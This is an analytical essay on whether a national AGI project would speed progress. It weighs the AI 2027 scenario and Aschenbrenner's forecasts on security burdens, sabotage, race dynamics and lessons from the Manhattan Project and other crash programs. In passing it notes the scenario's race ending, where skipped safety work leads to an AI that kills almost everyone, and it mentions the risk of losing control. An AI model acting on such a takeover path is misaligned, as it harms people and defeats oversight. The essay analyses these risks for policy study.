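In AI 2027, security measures slow OpenBrain only slightly. The company loses some staff when the government demands security clearances in May 2027, but AI already does so much of the work that the loss is "only somewhat costly". Closing many of the data centers' fast outside connections brings a "relatively low penalty to progress". OpenBrain keeps the links between the data centers that are training models, because slowing those would delay research too much. The scenario doesn't quantify any of these slowdowns, and Dean forecasts how secure the company becomes without estimating how much research time it loses.

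He does project that the number of employees with access to recent algorithmic secrets falls from 2,000 in December 2026 to 300 in April 2027 and 100 by the end of the year. By a rough estimate from METR's simple timelines model, software research would slow by about 17% to 49% if 85% of the researchers stopped contributing and nothing else changed. The real slowdown would be smaller because people without access could still do less sensitive work, and in the story AI takes over most of what they did before. But the slowdown stays small only if the government waits until AI has automated coding. A government that imposed the same limits a year earlier, to leave more time for a speedup, would lose much more research.

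The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted broadly agreed that security levels 4 and 5 would be a heavy burden. Those who wanted strict security mostly accepted that it would hurt productivity, while those worried about productivity mostly accepted that the security was needed. They disagreed about whether the security was worth the burden. Their views are reasonable evidence that the burden is heavy, but not of how heavy, and only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research. The organizations that want more security are aware of the problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for example, proposes clearance-like systems for laboratories outside federal classified programs, along with standards that would let the laboratories keep innovating.

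Compartments could also cancel one of the main benefits of a merger. Trammell's argument implies that merging research teams saves time largely by ending duplicate work, which requires the teams to share results. If researchers in one compartment can't learn that an idea has already failed in another, they may well test it again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think compartments are a particular problem in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

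Isolated networks conflict more directly with pooled compute. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted rules for security level 5 that keep model weights inside "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single building, and a physical limit on its connections stops anyone from copying the weights out quickly. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. They warn that these rules might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and list the question as unresolved.

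In AI 2027, the American consolidation brings together chips from many data centers. Under the draft rules, the project could still use them to run experiments and copies of its AI researchers, but perhaps not for one large training run. At Aschenbrenner's growth rates, a training run 2.5 times as large equals nearly five months of progress, so the project might lose the larger part of its gain. This would be less of a problem for China, which has most of its chips at one site in the scenario.

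Security reviews also cause proportionally longer delays as research speeds up. If a round of experiments takes ten days and a review adds one day, the round takes 10% longer. If AI makes research 25 times as fast, the round takes about ten hours, and the same review makes it three and a half times as long. Running many experiments at once helps only when they don't depend on each other's results. AI could also do the reviews, and Dean expects superhuman AI to take over much of the surveillance and security work. But a government that didn't trust its AI would presumably want people to check.

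### How long it takes to lock down a laboratory

Dean estimates that a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to raise the protection of model weights from level 3 to level 5, even with help from AI that is superhuman at cybersecurity. He bases this partly on a workshop poll of 27 people. Six thought a government with more than $100 billion to spend could bring an entire frontier project to level 5 in under six months, while 15 disagreed.

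The group drafting the standard wants laboratories to be able to switch on level 5 within six months of deciding to. Laboratories would first need years to plan and produce secure buildings and chips with the right protections. The group is aiming for 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, laboratories on their current path will probably automate AI research before they reach level 5.

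A government that mobilizes late would therefore have to choose between running its project with weaker security and waiting for secure buildings to be finished. The choice largely doesn't arise in AI 2027, because OpenBrain reaches security level 5 in December 2027, the same month superintelligence arrives in the race ending. OpenBrain therefore does almost none of its research under the strictest rules. A real project that spent its last year of research at level 5 could easily be slower than the scenario suggests.

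### What secrecy does to the follower

Secrecy helps mainly by forcing a rival to make its own discoveries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold reduction each year. A rival that missed a year of these improvements and found none itself would need three times as much compute to catch up. Getting that much would take about nine and a half months if its compute grew fourfold a year, or 19 months if its compute only doubled each year, as China's does in the AI 2027 scenario.

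These delays are upper limits, because any serious rival would find many of the improvements on its own. They also slow only the follower, so even a long delay abroad doesn't bring the leader's next model any sooner.

Secrecy may also fail, so a project can lose all the research time that secrecy takes up and still miss much of the benefit. Dean asked ten people how likely it was that an American government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one spy or coerced employee, even after careful selection. Their answer was 51%, compared with 32% for a Chinese project. In AI 2027, China's last source inside OpenBrain remains in place after the security clearances.

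A follower usually gains more from openness. Dean expects Chinese companies to keep sharing ideas among themselves until they are close to the frontier, since they have few secrets that would help the United States. The leader has more to hide, but if it stops sharing its work, outside researchers can no longer find its mistakes or build on what it has done. If every laboratory does the same, each has fewer ideas to borrow. Wartime projects faced a similar tension between compartmentalizing work and exchanging ideas.

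### Where the sabotage figures come from

AI 2027 also assumes that the United States and China sabotage each other's research. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% by February 2028. Both figures include the delay from China's own defenses, such as repeatedly checking data for tampering. OpenBrain's defenses slow it too, "to a lesser extent", but the scenario gives no figure.

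Dean gives figures for the race ending.

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of DeepCent by the US | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of OpenBrain by China | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The 40% slowdown is loosely based on a poll of ten people at a security workshop. They considered a cyberwar in which each side's AI can complete hacking tasks up to a certain length, measured by how long the tasks would take a team of top experts. They estimated that the American AI would have to handle tasks about 23 times as long as its rival's for the United States to gain at least one month of extra lead within three months. One month lost in three is a slowdown of about 33%. In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI can handle tasks 50 times as long as DeepCent's by December 2027, so a figure slightly above 33% is consistent with the poll.

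The poll gives much less support to the figures in the slowdown ending, where the two companies have AIs of similar capability in December and progress multipliers of 200 and 150 by February. Dean assumes that hacking ability rises with the multiplier, so OpenBrain's advantage in hacking should be far less than 23-fold. OpenBrain does have five times as much compute, so it can run more hackers at once, which might explain part of the slowdown. Still, the 25% and the later 40% are mostly guesses, and the smaller percentages for earlier dates also rest on Dean's judgment.

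One of his examples doesn't match the table. He writes that China reduces OpenBrain's multiplier in August 2027 from 27.78 to 25, a 10% cut. The table gives 3% for that effect and 10% for the American effect on China, so he may have mixed up the two directions.

Even if the percentages are right, the time lost is small. Working 25% more slowly in December and January and 40% more slowly in February and March sets DeepCent back only about 1.3 months before OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April. OpenBrain's lead grows by that amount, but it doesn't reach superintelligence any sooner. If anything, it gets there slightly later because of Chinese attacks and its own precautions.

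### How a race changes the pace

Race pressure could shorten timelines in several ways. A government that fears a rival could keep paying for chips after private investors lose interest. The same fear could lead a laboratory to test its models less, or to use them in research before anyone outside has examined them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research, and outside evaluators get only a week with a smaller version of Agent-3 before its public release.

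A longer wait before public release wouldn't delay AGI much, because the company's researchers already have the model. Testing causes a longer delay if it has to finish before the model can help build its successor. If each of three successive models had to wait two months for testing, superintelligence could arrive up to six months later. A company that dropped the tests because of a race would save that time.

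The same pressure can also weaken security. In early 2026 of the scenario, OpenBrain's security team mostly cannot introduce policies that would slow research. A year later, China steals Agent-2. Hurrying thus helps OpenBrain reach the next model sooner, but also narrows its lead over China, which adds to the pressure to hurry.

A race could lengthen timelines by provoking attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that the major powers may soon deter each other from building destabilizing AI. Data centers are vulnerable to cyberattack and other sabotage, so a state that tried to build superintelligence alone should expect its rivals to disable the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and stresses that it is describing a possible situation rather than recommending attacks.

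*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says such a standoff may arise by default. States could start by launching cyberattacks and corrupting rivals' models, and in extreme cases could destroy data centers or parts of the chip supply chain. If the threat of sabotage worked, a national project would delay superintelligence for as long as the standoff lasted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several people who doubt it would work, including David Abecassis, whose article discusses what would have to change before the proposal met the conditions for deterrence.

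Sabotage does less damage in AI 2027, where it slows projects but doesn't stop them. The Pentagon draws up plans for physical attacks on Chinese data centers, but the United States reaches superintelligence in both endings without carrying them out. Dean tentatively expects the cyberwar to favor the defenders by 2028. If he is wrong, both countries could fall far behind the scenario's timeline.

Export controls slow the follower, as they do by mid-2026 in the AI 2027 scenario, but they also give it less to lose from a conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Such a war would also hurt the United States. In AI 2027, Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips, and Chinese hawks want to act against the island for that reason.

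As a rough calculation, suppose that American AI compute normally grows 2.25-fold a year, which is Dean's projection for the world, and that a war cuts off 80% of new chips. After one year the country would have 1.25 times its original compute and be almost nine months behind the trend. OpenBrain's takeover of its rivals' chips puts it 13 or 14 months ahead at the same growth rate, so the war would cancel about two-thirds of that gain. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that nobody attacks the data centers.

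### Whether a clear lead makes a race safer

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would be decisive in war. They also assume that governments are rational and know what is at stake, and they argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. They might use cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centers and chip factories, hoping to keep the war small.

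They argue that a state can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the importance of superintelligence, can't detect the project, or believe they can still win the race. Rivals who don't understand its importance would contradict the assumption that governments are informed, and a project of this size is unlikely to go undetected. Rivals would believe they can still win only if the race were close, and the United States could lose a close race.

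They also expect a race to raise the risk of losing control of the AI, because developers would be under pressure to finish before their safety methods were ready. The technology would be decisive only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. Even a successful project would give whoever ran it enormous power at home, and it would have to work quickly and in secret, without public debate.

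Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which both countries prefer that nobody race and each races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, reliable inspections could be enough to prevent a race, since neither country would want to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses a mathematical model to support a similar conclusion, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

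Aschenbrenner answers that China would be too tempted to cheat, and that a clear American lead is safer because it allows time for caution. This is a good argument against a close race. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, a clear lead also gives a rival the strongest reason to attack. China might tolerate being two months behind and still hope to catch up, but it would have little hope of doing so if it were two years behind.

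The disagreement depends mainly on whether China could stop an American project by force, and whether it would know how far behind it was. If sabotage is ineffective or the lead stays hidden, Aschenbrenner's plan could work. If sabotage is effective and China can see the lead, it might not accept a lead long enough for a safe pause. The leading country could perhaps solve this by offering a deal while it was ahead, but being ahead can also make caution look unnecessary. In the race ending of AI 2027, China offers major concessions in return for a pause when it is three months behind, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

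### Faster research or less safety work

A race could bring superintelligence forward because researchers get more done each month or because they skip work they would otherwise have done. AI 2027 suggests roughly how much time skipping work could save. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence four months later in the ending where it retreats to models it can monitor. In that ending, the company also gains computing power from the consolidation, which the informal polls suggest might save up to two months, offsetting part of the delay. Skipping the safety work therefore saves OpenBrain roughly four to six months, at least twice as much as pooling the chips.

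The government may not have caused even this saving. OpenBrain's chief executive wants to continue at almost full speed, and the company might well have done so without government involvement. In that case, the state saved no time in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, a committee that includes government officials votes to slow down, so state involvement may have delayed superintelligence by several months.

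Other forecasts don't rely on skipped safety work. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to speed up progress and wants the government to use part of the American lead for safety work. Berg and Ho count only compute and leave out time for testing. At Aschenbrenner's growth rates, their compute advantage is worth 13 months of progress, so a project that followed his advice and paused for six months would give up about half of it.

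Skipping safety work also saves time less reliably than speeding up research does, because a laboratory may have to do the skipped work later. OpenBrain has to do it in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. In the race ending it never does, and in 2030 the successor to its AI kills almost everyone.

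## What the Manhattan Project and other crash programs show about speed

Forecasters who expect a national AGI project often name it after the Manhattan Project, and sometimes base its budget on that program's. Aschenbrenner uses the language of wartime mobilization, and Berg and Ho use the peak shares of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. These programs suggest that a state can bring a technology forward by years. But in the clearest cases the state paid for something nobody else was going to build, and most of the money for the bomb went into factories. AGI also needs factories, but private buyers are already paying for them.

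### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

Ord (2022) treats the making of the bomb as a reference case for transformative technologies such as AI, partly because its importance was clear from the start. At that stage, though, its importance was clearer to the physicists than to the officials they asked for money. The table takes its dates from the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* and Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022), and the total cost from Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013).

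| Date | Event | Money |
|---|---|---|
| March 1939 | Experiments in New York show that splitting uranium atoms releases neutrons, so a chain reaction might be possible | $2,000, borrowed from a friend |
| October 1939 | Albert Einstein's letter reaches President Roosevelt, who sets up a uranium committee | $6,000 promised |
| November 1940 | Columbia University starts work under a larger federal contract | $40,000 |
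| December 1941 | The United States enters the war, and Roosevelt asks for full speed | |
| May 1942 | Scientists propose pilot plants for five production methods | About $100 million expected for each method |
| December 1942 | A team in Chicago achieves the first controlled chain reaction | |
| May 1943 | Civilian scientists hand the research over to the Army | $19 million in research contracts so far |
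| July and August 1945 | The Army tests a bomb and uses two against Japan | $1.89 billion by the end of the year |

The physicist Leo Szilard, who helped Einstein draft the letter, had already asked the Army and Navy for money without success. He thought an experiment large enough to produce a chain reaction might need 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium and cost about $35,000. The committee's $6,000 arrived only in the spring of 1940. From the end of June 1939 until then, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

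A second gap followed in June 1940. The committee's chairman dissolved its technical advisory group because several members were foreigners or recent citizens, which might look bad if the project failed and Congress investigated. Work then stopped for about six months.

Szilard believed that official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. The two gaps add up to about 15 months, so his estimate is plausible for the work on chain reactions. It is less clear that the bomb would have come a year sooner. An earlier chain reaction would have helped make plutonium, but not the enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb.

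Some scientists had doubts too. In early 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi, who later led the Chicago experiment, put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. As late as August 1940, experiments had not settled whether one was possible, according to a memorandum in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

A British report helped change minds in July 1941. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the report estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, would be enough for a bomb, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. The bomb took four years, even with nearly unlimited money for most of that time.

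The full Manhattan Project effort lasted 44 months, from December 1941 to August 1945. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, spending peaked in 1944, more than two years after the effort began. Berg and Ho assume three years of spending at Apollo's peak rate, with no time to build up to it. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives five months after the American consolidation.

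### What the money sped up

A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor produces from the rest. Scientists had three ways of separating uranium-235 and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. Nobody knew which would work on a large scale, so they pursued all five at once.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) points out that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked best. The centrifuge then proved intractable, and the government canceled its production plant in November 1942. If the government had backed only the centrifuge, it could have lost most of a year before starting again with another method.

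The Army also began building plants before scientists had proved the methods. This is production at risk, which means paying for a factory before knowing whether its product will work. The factory is ready sooner if the product works, but the money is lost if it doesn't. The heavy-water plants cost $27 million and served mainly as a backup in case graphite failed in the reactors. Graphite worked, so the project made little use of the plants.

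Wellerstein calculates that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants for producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Nearly three-quarters of spending was for construction and other one-off costs. Research contracts from before the Army took over made up about 1% of the total.

The government's legal powers also sped up the project. It could use the top priority rating, AAA, to get materials first. The government took land under a 1942 war powers law, and some residents had only 30 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. Research contractors almost always started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract.

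Money did much less to speed up steps that depended on an earlier result. Engineers could not be sure a plutonium reactor would work until someone had produced a chain reaction. Even after the Chicago reactor did so, it would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

Los Alamos met a similar problem in 1944. It had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. Physicists learned only from reactor-made samples that this plutonium would start its chain reaction too early and spoil the explosion. The laboratory dropped the design that summer and turned most of its effort to a harder one, which used explosives to compress the plutonium. A larger budget in 1942 could hardly have revealed the problem, because the samples didn't exist yet.

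### The trade-off between time and cost

Economists have studied how much sooner a developer can finish a project by spending more. In a 1962 book on weapons programs, M. J. Peck and F. M. Scherer described three ways to do this. A developer can put more people on the work, start a step before all the information from the previous one is in, or pursue several approaches in parallel.

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, modeled parallel approaches. Suppose that there are N approaches, that each takes one period and fails with probability q, and that one success is enough. The chance that at least one works is

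1 − q^N.

One of his examples has ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, so the project has an 89% chance of success. The developer can try them one at a time and stop at the first success, or try several at once. The table shows results calculated from his formulas.

| Approaches tried at a time | Expected time, in periods | Expected cost, in multiples of one approach |
|---|---|---|
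| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Trying two approaches at a time instead of one saves two periods for about 11% more money. Going from five to ten saves only a third of a period and raises the cost by about 50%. Scherer showed that, quite generally, each further saving in time costs more than the last.

The first gains in speed sometimes add no cost. Scherer's 2011 paper repeats an example by the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter. A prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million to finish. Otherwise it needs another 50 months and $100 million. Starting with one prototype, the air force gets a finished aircraft in an average of 58 months, at an average cost of $90 million. Building two in parallel lowers the averages to 50.8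 months and $88 million, because at least one is more likely to be a good design.

By the same arithmetic, five prototypes would take about 42 months and cost $104 million. No number of prototypes could bring the average below 40 months, since even the best design needs 20 months of testing and 20 of development. This serial bottleneck resembles the plutonium problem at Los Alamos.

Real projects offer little data to check these models against, because nobody can run the same project twice at different speeds. Learning can also strengthen the case for trying approaches one at a time, if each attempt teaches developers how to do the next one better, or for parallel work, if teams working side by side learn from one another.

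Adding people may be the least reliable of Peck and Scherer's three methods. In software, adding staff beyond a certain point can make a project take longer, although the evidence for this is anecdotal, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

The strongest part of this research supports pursuing several approaches in parallel, and merging AI companies could easily reduce the number of approaches. The Manhattan Project funded five production methods at once, whereas in AI 2027 the American government closes five rival AGI projects and gives most of their chips to one company.

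### Other crash programs

The best-known crash programs are the ones that worked, so the table also includes three that missed their aims.

| Program | Period | Main source of speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime penicillin | 1941 to 1945 | Waived antitrust rules, priority for equipment, production at risk | Mass production by mid-1944 |
| Apollo | 1961 to 1969 | One guaranteed customer, overlapping design and construction | Moon landing before the deadline |
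| Operation Warp Speed | May to December 2020 | Parallel bets, guaranteed purchase, production at risk | Vaccines on time, doses late |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 to 1992 | Pooled research on one approach | Prototype computers with little commercial use |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983 to 1993 | Chips, software and applications developed together | No machine intelligence of the kind planned |
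| War on cancer (US) | From 1971 | More research money | No cure by 1976, as some supporters had hoped |

By the time the government took up penicillin, the problem was producing enough of it. Alexander Fleming had found it in 1929, and an Oxford team had purified it but couldn't make enough for human tests. American officials persuaded reluctant drug companies to take part, obtained antitrust waivers so they could share information, and got them scarce equipment. Gross and Sampat report that output rose from 40 million units a month in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. One patient needed about a million units, so monthly output went from enough for about 40 patients to enough for about 650,000.

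The same program also backed efforts to make penicillin synthetically. Some scientists promised synthetic penicillin within months, but they did not succeed before the war ended. The attempt may have slowed the successful approach, because companies hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug might make worthless. Pursuing several approaches at once can therefore delay the one that works, in addition to using money on those that fail.

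Apollo took a little over eight years, from President Kennedy's request to Congress in May 1961 to the landing in July 1969, and cost about $25 billion. NASA overlapped steps it would normally have taken in order. For example, it chose a company to build the main spacecraft in November 1961 but didn't decide until July 1962 how astronauts would get down to the Moon. It also tested all the stages of its largest rocket together on the first flight instead of one by one. Haste also contributed to a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, and NASA flew no crew for the next 21 months.

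The Manhattan Project was an explicit model for Operation Warp Speed, the American coronavirus vaccine program. The government backed several vaccines at once, while companies ran trials in parallel and built production capacity before they had the results. Regulators authorized the first vaccine seven months after the program was announced, but by January 2021 companies had delivered far fewer doses than the program's target of 300 million.

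Operation Warp Speed is the crash program most like an AGI project, because private companies were already at work when it began. Federal money paid for most of the development of Moderna's vaccine. Pfizer took none for development, though it had an advance order worth $1.95 billion, and American regulators authorized its vaccine a week before Moderna's. The comparison is weak, since Pfizer was a much larger company and its German partner, BioNTech, had support from the German government. But it suggests that, for a well-funded company, a guaranteed purchase may produce much of the speedup that direct control would.

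### Programs that missed their aims

Two of the failed programs aimed to build machine intelligence. Japan's Fifth Generation project brought together researchers from rival companies to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. It relied on logic programming, in which a computer derives answers from stated facts and rules, and on special hardware to run it. The researchers did build parallel computers, but ordinary commercial machines improved so quickly that few customers wanted special ones. The national project had bet heavily on a single approach, which turned out to be the wrong one.

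The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear of Japan. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA planned a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles, and it funded the chips and software for them at the same time, so the applications depended on components that nobody had yet invented. The program produced useful computing research, but the extra funding prompted by competition with Japan did not produce the breakthroughs these applications needed, and DARPA gave up on its larger goals in the late 1980s.

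Both programs started decades before anyone had methods that worked. Today's AI companies have such methods, which is a good reason to expect a modern project to do better. It also means that most of the difference between 1983 and 2026 comes from progress that did not need a crash program.

President Nixon launched the war on cancer by signing the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and federal spending on cancer research rose steeply. But cancer is many diseases with many causes, and scientists understood too little about them for the money to produce a cure as soon as some campaigners had hoped. The research did contribute to later treatments, but the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991.

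### What wartime research funding achieved

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the early work on the bomb, offers broader evidence about crash programs than the bomb project alone. It spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, for work ranging from radar to malaria drugs. Its annual budget grew from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million two years later. Gross and Sampat think the OSRD is often a better model for modern research problems than the Manhattan Project.

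Radar was one of the fastest successes. MIT opened a laboratory in November 1940, months before it signed the contract, and by February 1941 the Army was asking it for experimental sets. The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people. But physicists already understood the basic science, and Britain had just given the United States the cavity magnetron, the component that made the new radar practical.

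OSRD was slower when it needed a discovery. Its malaria program tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The best result, chloroquine, came too late for the war. The military instead relied on atabrine, which was on the market before the war, once researchers had shown it was safe and effective.

*The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) shows that OSRD's medical research as a whole had mixed results during the war and large effects afterwards. It compares subjects that received wartime contracts with those that did not. According to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*, the funding was still increasing research decades later, by about 60% in subjects that had been new in the 1940s and by just under 20% in established ones. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) finds that wartime research contracts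 also created clusters of technology companies, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s.

Unlike most claims about crash programs, these studies include a comparison, but they measure the growth of research rather than months saved on a particular invention. They suggest that research funding can change a field greatly and still come too late for a deadline a few years away. A government that entered AI research in 2027 to reach AGI in 2028 would need much quicker returns.

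### How well the analogy fits AGI

By December 1941, physicists knew enough to plan factories, even though nobody had produced a chain reaction. They knew that uranium releases neutrons when it splits, and they had estimated how many kilograms a bomb would need. AI companies also have a method that works and improves fairly predictably with more compute, but nobody can estimate how much compute AGI needs the way physicists estimated a critical mass.

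The analogy with crash programs best supports a speedup if the method for building AGI is known and the remaining work is too expensive for private companies. If AI companies already know the method, they may be so close to AGI that a state could save little time. If they don't, a government buying more chips won't give them the missing idea.

*Notes on Dark Sun*, a forum post about the history of the hydrogen bomb, argues that this weapon is a better analogy for today's AI than the atomic bomb. Physicists were scaling up a powerful technology they already had, secrets leaked to a rival, and a lack of computing power held back the work. The project also had to wait for an idea. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, but its designers found a workable design only in early 1951, so a larger factory would have had nothing useful to build for about the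 first year. The first full test followed in November 1952.

The analogy fails most clearly on private funding. In October 1939 Szilard asked Union Carbide, a large chemical company, to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, but the company would only sell it. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940, but no foundation or company would have built a uranium plant the size of Oak Ridge's. Without the state, the bomb would probably have come many years later, if at all.

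The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend more than that on capital projects every month, even after adjusting for inflation since 2012. For that reason alone, a government that joined them would save much less time than the US government did with the bomb.

By one measure, OSRD's research had involved 78% of America's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists by October 1941. Many of them had been working on something else, so the government could add a lot of talent to its projects by redirecting them. A national AI project could move leading AI researchers to a new employer, but it couldn't add many of them to the field, because most already work on AI.

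The Manhattan and Apollo projects also each had a specific goal and a single customer. Three economists cited by Gross and Sampat use this to argue that neither is a good model for climate research, and the objection partly applies to AGI. People disagree about what would count as AGI, while everyone could see whether a bomb exploded or astronauts came home from the Moon. But a government could give its project a narrower goal, such as building a superhuman coder.

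The comparison is strongest on the industrial side. Wellerstein argues that Germany never came close to a bomb mainly because it never turned its laboratory understanding into an industrial program. AI development also depends on industry, for chips and electricity, and a state could at least speed up permits.

But the American government built its uranium and plutonium plants largely from scratch and on its own territory, while most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan that are already fully booked with private orders. The wartime government also had emergency powers that the public accepted. Without a war or a comparable emergency, an AI project would probably face lawsuits over land and electricity of the kind the Manhattan Project could mostly override.

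The Manhattan Project analogy would fit much better if private AI investment collapsed, because the state would again be paying for what nobody else would finance. But the project took 37 months from its official start in June 1942 to the first test, so a government hoping to save time this way would have to begin years before it expected AGI.

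## What governments have done since 2025, compared with the scenarios

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly started a project that pools rival companies' chips to build AGI. The American government has mostly helped companies build with their own money by offering federal land, faster permits and contracts. Its most forceful step was to bar a leading laboratory from Pentagon work after a dispute over military uses of AI. China's leading laboratories are still separate companies, whereas in AI 2027 they begin merging in mid-2026.

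This counts against AI 2027's account of China more than against either forecast for the United States. Aschenbrenner expected the American project to start in "late 26/27/28", a window that has only just opened, and AI 2027 places the American consolidation in November 2027. Both forecasts would be consistent with the American government having done nothing so far.

| Measure | Date | Public money or compute | Legal force | Nearest step in a scenario | Effect |
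|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for an AGI Manhattan Project | November 2024 | None, and no sum proposed | Advice to Congress | Aschenbrenner's project, late 2026 to 2028 | None so far |
| Stargate, a data center venture for OpenAI | January 2025 | No federal money; $500 billion of private money announced | None | Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, about 2030 | Adds compute, but privately |
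| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies | July 2025 | Up to $800 million | Contracts | The contract with OpenBrain in AI 2027, late 2026 | Hardly any |
| Faster federal permits for data centers | July 2025 | No sum named | Executive order | Aschenbrenner's permit reforms, undated | Removes some delay |
| Federal sites for data centers | From July 2025 | Land | Leases | Special economic zones in AI 2027, 2028 | May remove some delay |
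| Federal stake in the chipmaker Intel | August 2025 | $8.9 billion, already awarded | Share purchase | None | Little so far |
| Genesis Mission, an AI program for science | November 2025 | Existing federal computers; no sum named | Executive order | Aschenbrenner's project | Pools some compute, but for science |
| Exclusion of Anthropic from Pentagon work | February and March 2026 | None | Procurement law | Plan to use the DPA in AI 2027, August 2027 | Could have delayed one company |
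| Request to limit access to Claude Mythos | Spring 2026 | None | None | Oversight committee in AI 2027, October 2027 | Delays customers, not research |
| US rule on remote access to chips | November 2026 | None | License requirement | Tighter export controls in AI 2027, August 2027 | Delays Chinese laboratories |
| Chinese plans for AI laws and safety standards | November 2026 | No sum named | Stated intention | Merger of Chinese laboratories in AI 2027, mid-2026 | None yet |

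The Pentagon signed contracts with AI companies more than a year earlier than in AI 2027, and the tighter chip controls came nine months earlier. But neither step gives an American laboratory a larger share of the country's chips. In AI 2027, a forced sale of rivals' compute does that, and nothing similar has happened yet.

### Manhattan Projects without a budget

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, and all 12 members approved the text. They wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies and to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a DX rating, so that manufacturers would fill those orders first.

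The commissioners didn't specify a budget or completion date, or estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive. The DX rating might achieve less than they hoped. If every AI company has the same priority, their orders move ahead of those from carmakers and phone makers, but not ahead of each other's.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) set out a plan by the company and its partners to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The plan included no federal money. The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi. Spread evenly, the investment comes to $125 billion a year, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would equal in 2025.

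The announced sum has not necessarily been spent, and OpenAI has since changed the plan. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, by spring 2026 OpenAI had reportedly dropped data centers in Britain and Norway and was leasing capacity instead of owning it jointly. It had also signed contracts for 10 GW of compute, three years ahead of schedule. A government project to speed up OpenAI would therefore have to improve on a pace that was already ahead of schedule.

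In November 2025, President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. Officials also compared the mission's scale with that of the Apollo program, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

The Genesis Mission has a different purpose from Aschenbrenner's project. The Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models on one platform, then use it on at least 20 problems in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and materials. The department had 90 days to list the available computers and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on one problem.

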